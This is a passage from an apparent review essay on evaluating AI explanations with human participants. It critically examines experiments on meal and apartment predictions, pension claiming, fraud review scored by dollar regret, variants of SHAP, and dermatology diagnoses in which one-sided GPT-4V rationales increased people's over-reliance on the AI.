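The two kinds of explanation tied on overall accuracy in both experiments, so the proxy task gave the right result on that measure. When the AI was wrong, however, people making decisions answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% of the time with ingredient lists (p = 0.01), a difference the proxy task had not shown. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite this study as finding that success at predicting the model did not predict success at deciding, but the accuracy figures support a narrower conclusion.

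The people making decisions preferred the version with which they caught fewer mistakes, so their preferences were also a poor guide. A designer who followed the preferences from the proxy task would have correctly chosen the examples, but probably only by luck.

How much the difference matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. When it was right, participants did slightly better with ingredient lists than with examples (81% against 78%), though that gap could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, examples raise accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 3 when it is right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than one time in six. With a more reliable AI, examples would be justified only if the mistakes they help people catch were especially serious.

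The second experiment also measured the effect of adding explanations to recommendations, and found a positive one. People working alone were right 46% of the time, about the same as chance. With recommendations they reached 68%, and with explanations as well they reached 74% (p = 0.02), while copying the AI every time would have scored 75%. The p-value treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as if they were independent, so the evidence for the six-point gain from explanations is weaker than it looks.

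### Where the attention goes

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much attention each task demands. People who have to predict the AI's decision can hardly avoid studying its explanation, but people judging a plate of food can glance at the recommendation and skip the rest. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis, and 61% of participants in the proxy task said the ingredient lists made them think harder. Participants preferred the easier format when they all had to think through the explanations. The researchers suspect that when participants could skip that effort, many accepted the recommendation without checking the list, and may have thought the AI more competent because its explanation looked demanding.

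The researchers did not record what participants read, so this account is a conjecture. They also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, as in the proxy task. This fits the conjecture, since people who have to talk about an explanation must first look at it. But eight out of 11 could easily be chance. These participants also agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result. The two online experiments also differed in pay, in the wording of the explanations and in whether participants knew the true fat content, any of which might have affected the ratings.

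The apartment-price study that Liao and Varshney describe gives stronger evidence of a gap between predicting a model's output and using the model to make decisions, because the same people did both. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people looked at apartments in New York. Those helped by a model guessed what price it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight, but the predictions were the same for all the ordinary apartments.

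People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they were no more likely to follow those predictions than people who saw an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The clearest example of people missing a mistake when they could see the model's formula involved an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom.

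These participants cannot simply have ignored the formula, because the two-feature version had just helped them guess the model's price. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note saying that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared. This suggests a broader version of the attention account, in which a prediction task directs people's attention to the model, but catching its mistakes also requires looking carefully at the case.

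### When to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction*, a 2025 paper by Shymanski and colleagues, tests whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. Americans can claim their Social Security retirement pension at any age from 62 to 70. If they wait, they get larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long they will live. For married couples, it can also depend on the benefits each spouse has earned.

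The researchers recruited 189 people online, very few of whom called themselves experts. They told participants how long each of several imaginary people would live and asked them to choose the age at which that person should claim a pension. A public online calculator supplied the best answers. Everyone did ten practice scenarios and saw the best age after each. One group of 63 saw nothing else. A second group also saw a placebo explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The third saw what the paper calls an actionable explanation, for example that this person will live a long time and so should wait for larger payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

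| Average error, in years | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations were about half a year closer to the best age than the placebo group (p = 0.0025). They were also about a third of a year closer than the group with no explanation, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073). They did earn significantly larger bonuses than the group with no explanation (p = 0.036). The placebo group performed about as well as the group with no explanation, according to a statistical test for equivalence.

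Most of the third group's lead over the group with no explanation already existed during practice. Explanations may have started to help after the first scenario, but the third group may also have been slightly better from the start, since there was no test before the practice.

At the end, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI, measured by statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", was nearly the same for placebo and actionable explanations (p = 0.84). Satisfaction with the practice section also did not differ reliably among the three groups.

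The third rating asked more specifically whether the explanations had helped participants understand the scenarios and solve later ones. The actionable explanations scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.091), and the study was too small to establish that the two kinds of explanation were equivalent. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using general questions about enjoyment and satisfaction, but it leaves open whether a question about a specific benefit would work in a larger sample.

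People who made smaller errors rated the practice section higher (r = -0.39) and the explanations more helpful (r = -0.32). But they gave those ratings after seeing their test errors and bonuses, so they may have been rating their own results.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a separate experiment by the same three researchers, with the same three conditions. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites it as earlier work. The researchers taught online workers two chess tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (trapping a piece in front of a more valuable one). The placebo explanation was that a move was the most advantageous, while an actionable one might add that it "forks the king and rook with your pawn".

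During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanations. On the test, when the help was gone, the placebo group's average score fell by 21% and was the lowest of the three. The actionable group scored significantly higher on the test than the placebo group (p = 0.024), but not than the group with no explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the groups. Researchers who had measured only practice scores would have concluded that placebo explanations worked.

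The chess result is the weaker of the two. The researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts because participants had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Discarding poor performances could bias the result, although the share discarded was almost the same in each group, at 43% to 44%.

Together, the experiments support the claim that people can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with one that teaches them something. They are much less informative about explanation methods, because the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. Participants were also trying to learn a subject rather than decide whether to accept a model's advice.

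### What satisfaction ratings pick up

Many studies use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They checked whether it could separate good explanations from bad ones by asking eight students and junior researchers to rate examples of each, which is a very small test for such a widely used scale.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, adapted five of its questions for an experiment with 200 people. Participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves, using a heat map meant to highlight the part of the curve that mattered. The researchers moved the highlighting to overlap the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted correctly 69% of the time with the fully correct heat map, but 54% and 53% of the time with the two least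 accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, 40% and 37% of people in those two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with the fully correct heat map.

The ratings moved in the right direction but too little. They were also almost no help in identifying which individuals understood the AI, except when the explanations were fully correct. In practice nobody knows in advance whether an explanation is correct, and ratings seem least informative when it has errors, which is when a check is most needed.

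Written explanations from language models make the problem worse because they are so fluent. In the exam-question study by Palod and colleagues, people said that 83% of the one-sided justifications had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but only 57% of the full reasoning traces had. A separate model wrote the justifications after the answers existed, so they could hardly have revealed how the first model reached those answers. Despite the gap in ratings, people judged the answers about equally well with either kind of explanation, at 58% and 60% correct.

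How often people follow the model is also easy to misread. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation, in a style ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not detectably improve their accuracy.

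Professionals can also become more confident without making better decisions, as analysts did in one of the experiments on fraud review. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may refuse to use a tool they dislike, even if it would help them. Buçinca and colleagues recommend collecting ratings in addition to measuring performance.

### When predicting the model is the job

These experiments can't show how often easy measures mislead. The participants were mostly lay people doing artificial tasks, and several studies included placebos or planted mistakes because those were likely to reveal a problem. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to apply both easy and demanding measures to a broad sample of explanation methods and uses.

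For some users, though, predicting what the model will do is the real task. A manager deciding which enquiries to hand to a language model needs to know which ones it will get wrong, and so does a tester who can check only a few hundred cases before release. An experiment that asks such people to predict the model's output measures the ability they need, provided the cases resemble the ones they will face.

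In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a yes-or-no question with a language model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a modified question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Participants predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, even though such explanations may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

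When the researchers used other language models in place of people, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The gains also varied with how the questions had been modified. An average over questions chosen for convenience may therefore be a poor estimate of how much an explanation would help a particular manager with her own enquiries.

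Baer and colleagues defend a wider use of prediction tasks. They call being able to predict what a model will do a "minimal requirement", and argue that explanations that cannot help people do this under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. If so, researchers could use a quick prediction task to discard bad methods before testing the rest on real decisions.

Asking people to predict an AI's answers seems a reasonable way to test explanations meant to convey its general behaviour, but it is less convincing for those meant to expose individual mistakes. Someone who sees bacon listed among the ingredients of a plate of apples has good reason to reject the AI's answer, even if she cannot predict its answer for the next plate. In the meal experiments, a prediction task would have given no reason to choose examples over ingredient lists, although people making decisions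 caught more of the AI's mistakes with the examples.

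## Three experiments on online fraud review

Fraud review is unusually well suited to application-grounded tests because reviewers make many short decisions, the merchant eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, and every mistake costs money. Three experiments published between 2021 and 2026 tested explanations in fraud review. Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, worked on all three, so the experiments are not independent.

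The first two experiments used payments from the online merchant in the opening example. The merchant's model automatically approves about 82% of payments and declines about 3%. Analysts review most of the rest, which form the review band. They can approve a payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. The senior colleague usually reaches the right answer but takes much longer.

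### An experiment in which half the payments were fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts 1,300 past payments from the review band. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the payment details. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they also saw an explanation of the score from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast form of SHAP for models made of decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for such models). Each explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. All three methods used this format, so differences in appearance could not affect the analysts' responses.

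Fraud is fairly rare even in the review band, so the researchers picked a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. They also removed the option to escalate, so the analysts could only approve or decline.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
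| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

With the score, the analysts were faster but about as accurate as a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of the three explanation methods was significantly more accurate than the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the experiment had shown a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that the improvement was not significant. Pooling the three methods gives a gain of about seven percentage points with a p-value of roughly 0.06, if every decision counts as independent, which is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers had chosen 300 payments per method to detect differences of 15 points, so they could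 easily have missed a real gain of half that size.

The unusual sample probably lowered everyone's accuracy. With the score on screen, the analysts approved about 78% of payments. That approval rate might be sensible in their normal work, but half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so more than a quarter of the decisions had to be wrong.

The explanations differed a good deal. For a typical payment, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half of their six inputs, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs over the whole experiment, and one input appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME less helpful for deciding quickly, perhaps because a list that hardly changes between payments has little to do with the one they are reviewing.

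### A second experiment, closer to the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues (final version published in 2024) ran another experiment with the same three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen. They changed most of the artificial features of the first experiment.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
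| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy | Dollar regret |
| Payments for each version of the screen | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant |
| Questions after each decision | About the explanation, if there was one | About confidence and information, for every version |

The random explanations listed randomly chosen inputs to the model. The irrelevant ones listed facts such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the card number. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), an earlier experiment with placebos, had found that real feature attributions helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions, which was a reason to test whether the content of explanations mattered here.

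### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy gives equal weight to blocking a legitimate $20 sale and approving a $2,000 fraud. Dollar regret measures the revenue the merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a share of what it would have earned if every decision had been right.

A legitimate payment of value *v* is worth *v* now, plus an expected 3*v* in future business from the same customer. If the analyst declines it, the customer has a 50% chance of giving up on the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, so the expected loss is 0.5*v* + 0.1 × 3*v* = 0.8*v*. Declining a fraudulent payment costs nothing, but approving one costs 3*v* because the merchant loses the goods, refunds the real cardholder, pays a surcharge, and may attract more fraud or a penalty from the card companies.

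Suppose an analyst reviews three payments.

| Payment | Decision | Possible revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $100 | Approved | $400 | $0 |
| Honest, $50 | Declined | $200 | $40 |
| Fraudulent, $40 | Approved | $0 | $120 |
| Total | | $600 | $160 |

The regret is 160/600, or 26.7%. (The paper lists the cost of a missed fraud as −3, but its formula adds up losses and needs +3. With −3, the missed fraud would count as a gain and the regret would be −13.3%. The published results are all positive and about the size that +3 would give, so the slip is probably only in the write-up.)

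An analyst who approved all three payments would have a regret of 20%, and so would one who declined all three. The two policies would cost the merchant the same amount, even though the first would be 67% accurate and the second 33%.

The problem is worse with realistic data. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time. The analysts' accuracy in the second experiment was at most 83.2% on any version of the screen, so judged by accuracy alone, the merchant would do better to approve every payment without review. But approving everything would have produced a regret of about 13%, assuming that frauds and honest sales have the same average value, and the analysts' regret was lower than that on every version.

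The parameters are partly guesswork. Amarasinghe and colleagues based the figure for future business on purchase records, which showed customers returning 2.3 times a year on average. They had no data on how often declined customers abandon the purchase, so they assumed half the time. They chose the values with the analysts after the experiment, so they could have picked numbers that suited them. To guard against this, they recalculated regret for a wide grid of values, with the cost of a missed fraud ranging from one to six times the payment. No combination produced a significant difference between any two versions of the screen.

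Another limitation of regret is that its calculation assumes a senior analyst always decides correctly, so someone who escalated every payment would have zero regret but would bring the business to a standstill. The researchers therefore reported regret alongside decision time, adding ten minutes to that time for each escalated payment.

### What the analysts did

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
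|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 79.2 s | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51.3 s | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 s | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random explanation | 56.3 s | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
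| Score and irrelevant explanation | 62.2 s | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score on its own raised accuracy by almost six points (p = 0.03) and cut the average time by 28 seconds. Regret barely changed, because the analysts declined fewer honest customers but caught about the same share of frauds, and missed frauds are the more expensive mistakes. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have reported a clear improvement in decisions.

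Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. It added about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Random and irrelevant explanations produced much the same decisions as real ones.

The times appear to include the ten-minute allowance for escalation. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations and only about six from quicker decisions. Without the allowance, the analysts spent about 38 seconds on a payment with the score alone and 48 or 49 with TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or random explanations. On these figures, the total was lower with random explanations than with TreeSHAP only because the analysts escalated fewer payments. This counts against Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that TreeSHAP took longer because it came first, and that the analysts had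 learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the random ones.

The analysts also became more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the payment details alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, and the last two increases were statistically significant. The analysts were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest regret, though the difference in regret could be due to chance.

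With the placebo explanations, which were random or irrelevant, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information they had been given as much worse. Lay people in the pension study were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. These professionals could tell them apart, but this had no detectable effect on their decisions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts afterwards, who described different habits. One ignored explanations that did not make sense and worked faster as a result. Another checked each explanation against the payment details, and thought this would get quicker as trust grew. The researchers doubt that analysts would spend time on this in live work, so the experiment probably caused some of the checking. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been, and one wanted all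 the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling.

Other teams have tried to make explanations quicker to read. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Analysts complained that SHAP charts were slow to interpret and required them to know how the model defined its inputs. The developers added short summaries written by a language model, for example about a sudden spike in incoming money, and analysts reported that they could form a first impression faster. They may well be right, but the fraud analysts in the merchant's experiment also felt that explanations were improving their work. Timing reviews with and without the summaries would show whether they save time.

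### What the null result can rule out

Amarasinghe and colleagues report no evidence that the explanations were useful. This is a much weaker claim than saying the explanations were useless, though readers may confuse the two. How far the experiment supports the stronger claim depends on how large a benefit it could have missed.

With 500 payments per version and accuracy around 82%, a difference must be at least about seven percentage points for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 significance level. Detecting a rise from 82% to 85% with the same probability would take about 2,400 payments per version, or about 1,900 at the looser 0.10 level that the researchers used.

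The experiment was less able to detect changes in the share of frauds caught, which matters most to regret. Each version of the screen included only about 75 fraudulent payments, so only a change of around 20 percentage points or more would have shown up reliably. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. If that drop is real, explanations did serious harm, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Regret is also noisy because a few large payments can dominate it. With LIME, it was 30% higher than with the score alone, but the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance. They report statistical power only for decision time, where it was almost 70% for the slowdown from explanations.

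The extra time also matters less financially than the quality of decisions. Suppose an analyst costs $30 an hour and the average payment is $100. The extra 16 seconds with TreeSHAP then cost about 13 cents per payment. One percentage point of regret costs about $3.40 per payment, since 85% of payments are honest and each of those is worth $400 to the merchant over time. Reducing regret by 0.04 points would cover the cost of the delay, or by 0.4 points if only a tenth of revenue is profit. The experiment could not have detected changes many times that size. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that slower decisions made the outcome worse for the business, which could be right during a holiday rush, when analysts have to clear a long queue. On an ordinary day, a small undetected improvement in decisions could outweigh the delay, and a small undetected decline could make explanations cost much more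 than the delay alone.

More payments would not make up for having only three analysts. Each analyst used every version of the screen, so differences in their general skill largely cancel out, but an explanation may help one analyst more than another. Suppose its effect on accuracy varies between analysts with a standard deviation of five points. Even with unlimited payments, an estimate of the average effect on fraud analysts in general would then have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The researchers got the same results after adjusting for individual analysts, which shows that no single analyst caused the slowdown, but not how a fourth would respond. The small number of analysts matters less if the question is only whether to give explanations to these three, who were all the analysts available for the job.

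Experiments in medicine sometimes do the opposite and recruit many experts for a few cases each. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) set a target of 250 clinicians, with each deciding on treatment for four patient cases in the main phase. The sample size calculation took into account that one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other. A merchant with three analysts can't recruit many experts, but several merchants using the same fraud software might be able to do so together.

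Another problem is that all the analysts saw the versions in the same order. They started with the payment details, then got the score, then the real explanations and finally the placebos. Any improvement with practice would have made the later versions look better. This makes the slowdown from explanations more convincing, since it appeared despite the extra practice, but some of the benefit credited to the score may have come from practice. The share of payments that the analysts declined also fell from 22% to 17% and then to between 12% and 16% as the experiment went on. Explanations may have made them more lenient, or they may have become more lenient over time anyway. A random order would have distinguished these possibilities.

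The analysts also never learned which decisions had been wrong. In their normal work they get regular feedback, which might teach them when to heed an explanation. And the review band contains the payments with the least certain scores. Explanations of more confident scores could be more useful, though analysts would need them less.

A null result is more informative when researchers decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then test whether they can rule out a larger one. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) did this with 102 undergraduates. A model had flagged ten people as earning more than $50,000 a year, and the students judged whether it was right, first without a SHAP explanation and then with one. They were correct 59% of the time without the explanation and 61% with it. The data ruled out a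 difference larger than the preset margin of five percentage points in either direction.

This is better evidence of no meaningful effect than a result that fails to reach significance. But the participants were students judging incomes from five facts about each person. They also saw every case twice and could repeat their first answer, which would make any effect of the explanation look smaller. A five-point margin would be too wide for a merchant who could profit from a one-point gain, so for fraud review the margin should be based on the dollar value of the decisions.

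### Eight versions of SHAP

Like the deletion test, SHAP needs a value to stand in for each absent input. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of value matters to the people who read the explanations. They compared eight versions of SHAP using the same screen layout, which showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest contributions, and automatic comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". They trained neural networks of the same design to approximate each version, so that none had better or faster software than the others.

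The 37 participants made 3,735 reviews, some without an explanation as a control. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, though about half of the 37 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. One of the five sets of cases came from real card payments. The others concerned health risks in pregnancy, two kinds of credit and personal income. For each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

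The next table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Version | What replaces an absent input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in the input's range, with equal chance | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
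| Marginal | Values taken together from a random real case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values taken separately from different real cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from real cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from real cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

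The conditional version raised confidence most, with an odds ratio of 1.58. Someone with a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence without the explanation would have a 61% chance after seeing it. No version significantly affected accuracy.

Like the earlier experiments, this one could have missed a useful gain. The 3,735 reviews were split among nine conditions, so each had about 415, fewer than the 500 in the merchant's experiment. For the joint-marginal version, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of a correct decision runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 76% to 87%.

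Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a severe risk of automation bias, a form of over-reliance. The warning is reasonable, but to demonstrate over-reliance they would have to show that people followed the model's wrong scores more often when they had explanations, and their main results do not separate out the cases with wrong scores. They do show that people depended heavily on the model in general. Participants were more likely to decide wrongly the further the score was from the truth (odds ratio 0.19), and this distance affected accuracy far more than any explanation did.

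In other respects the experiment returned to practices that Amarasinghe and colleagues, including Jesus and Bizarro, had criticised in the 2021 experiment. Participants had two options and no way to escalate, and the researchers judged their decisions by plain accuracy. Using accuracy was partly justified, because there is no agreed dollar value for a wrong judgement about a pregnancy, and a single measure let the researchers pool five sets of cases. But they could also have reported the loss in dollars for the card payments.

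The design did improve on the earlier ones by assigning explanations at random instead of in a fixed order. Participants became considerably faster as they reviewed more cases, so a fixed order can strongly bias comparisons of review time.

### Whether computed scores predict human results

Most of these experiments would be unnecessary if computed scores could predict which explanations help people. To test this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several scores for the explanations in their study. They checked whether the scores predicted which explanations people would find clear, and how confident people would be, after allowing for the difficulty of the case and the person's experience. The scores came from deletion tests, insertion tests (which restore inputs in order of importance instead of removing them), and measures of stability and of how far each explanation concentrated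 on a few inputs.

None of the scores predicted greater clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few inputs, although researchers often assume short explanations are easier to use. The filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test and was the most concentrated of the eight, but participants tended to find it confusing.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that standard scores are decoupled from "decision utility". The analysis did not test this, because it used the scores to predict clarity and confidence, not accuracy. Accuracy varied so little between versions that it could hardly have been predicted. Confidence is also a strange thing to predict, because a faithful explanation should make the reader less confident when the model has a poor reason for its score. A faithfulness score that predicted higher confidence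 would therefore be a cause for concern.

Better evidence on decisions comes from images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to classify photographs with the help of an AI and various heat maps. The heat maps' computed scores correlated poorly with how well people and the AI did together. When telling similar dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the AI on its own. But unlike fraud analysts looking at a list of 111 inputs, people looking at a photograph can often recognise what is in it without any explanation, which would hide the difference between a good heat map and a bad one.

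*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that common computed scores for these explanations were only weakly related to people's ratings of their quality, and that the relationship varied by dataset. Combining several scores did not reliably predict the ratings better, and often predicted them worse. This study again compared the scores with people's opinions of the explanations, not with their decisions.

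Baer and colleagues point out that much of this research compares existing methods, whose explanations differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. The differences in the explanations' scores are often small, so a real effect of faithfulness could easily be hidden by the effects of appearance and complexity. Experiments that use plainly wrong explanations avoid this problem, and they find that such explanations do harm. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues describe, incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they were not experts. But such experiments establish only that very bad explanations are worse than good ones.

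The experiment with wavy curves fills part of the gap because it varied only the position of the highlighting. Participants did about seven points worse with the 85% correct heat map than with the fully correct one, but this difference was inconclusive because the data were compatible with both no loss and a loss of more than ten points. Performance fell by a significant eight points between 85% and 70%. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more, but most participants were already close to guessing, so their performance could not fall much further.

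This suggests that computed scores may help reject bad explanations even if they don't help choose among good ones. A fraud team could reasonably discard a method that fails a faithfulness test badly, but a slightly better deletion score is not a good reason to prefer one version of SHAP to another. Even discarding a method requires some caution, because a deletion test on a real fraud model only estimates how correct an explanation is, and the estimate depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. Baer and colleagues knew exactly how correct each heat map was because they had invented the AI and its rule.

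## Skin diagnosis by lay people and by doctors

The fraud experiments had too few participants to show how much an explanation's value depends on who reads it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had many more: 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the detailed statistics here are from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the preprint's main figures for lay people.

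### Four displays and two orders

The lay people decided whether each photograph showed an ordinary mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They first learned some common warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape, an irregular border and several colours. Each person then judged 12 photographs, which the researchers selected so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

The physicians and students had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, using an autocomplete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

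The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest gave only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, so comparing the others with it measures the effect of adding an explanation. The second display added a heat map, and the third added three photographs with the same diagnosis from the AI's training data. The fourth added a written rationale for the diagnosis in a few bullet points.

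GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the rationales but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it each photograph with the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list only reasons supporting that diagnosis. The rationales were therefore one-sided, like those that Palod and colleagues tested with exam questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. GPT-4V was already an old model when the study appeared in 2026, and a newer one might write more accurate or more persuasive reasons.

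Participants also saw the AI's output in one of two orders. In the human-first order, they gave their own answer, saw the output and answered again. In the AI-first order, they first answered with the output visible, then reconsidered their answer with the output hidden.

### Lay people followed the rationale, right or wrong

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. The next table shows how each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points. These changes appear to come from the human-first group, since only that group made a first judgement without the AI. The last column is calculated from the two before it, for an AI that is correct on about 10 of every 12 photographs.

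| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Average at 83% AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written rationale led to the highest average accuracy, apparently mostly because people followed the AI more often. Compared with the bare prediction, the gain from good advice was about 1.6 times as large, but the loss from bad advice was also about 1.4 times as large. The loss would have shrunk if the rationale had helped people tell good advice from bad. Following the AI more often raised their average because the AI was better at the task than they were, and copying it every time would have scored 83%.

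The evidence for the individual differences is weaker than it looks in the table. The rationale's overall advantage of three points over the bare prediction could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Its larger gain when the AI was right and its larger loss when the AI was wrong could each be due to chance too. Combined, they give a significant result, because the gap in accuracy between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was about 11 points wider when people read a rationale (p = 0.032).

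Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained about 11 points more from a written rationale than from a heat map, and about nine points more than from similar photographs. Both differences were statistically significant. The study had no placebo explanations, but these poor rationales are nearly placebos, and the results suggest that fluent text can persuade people regardless of its content.

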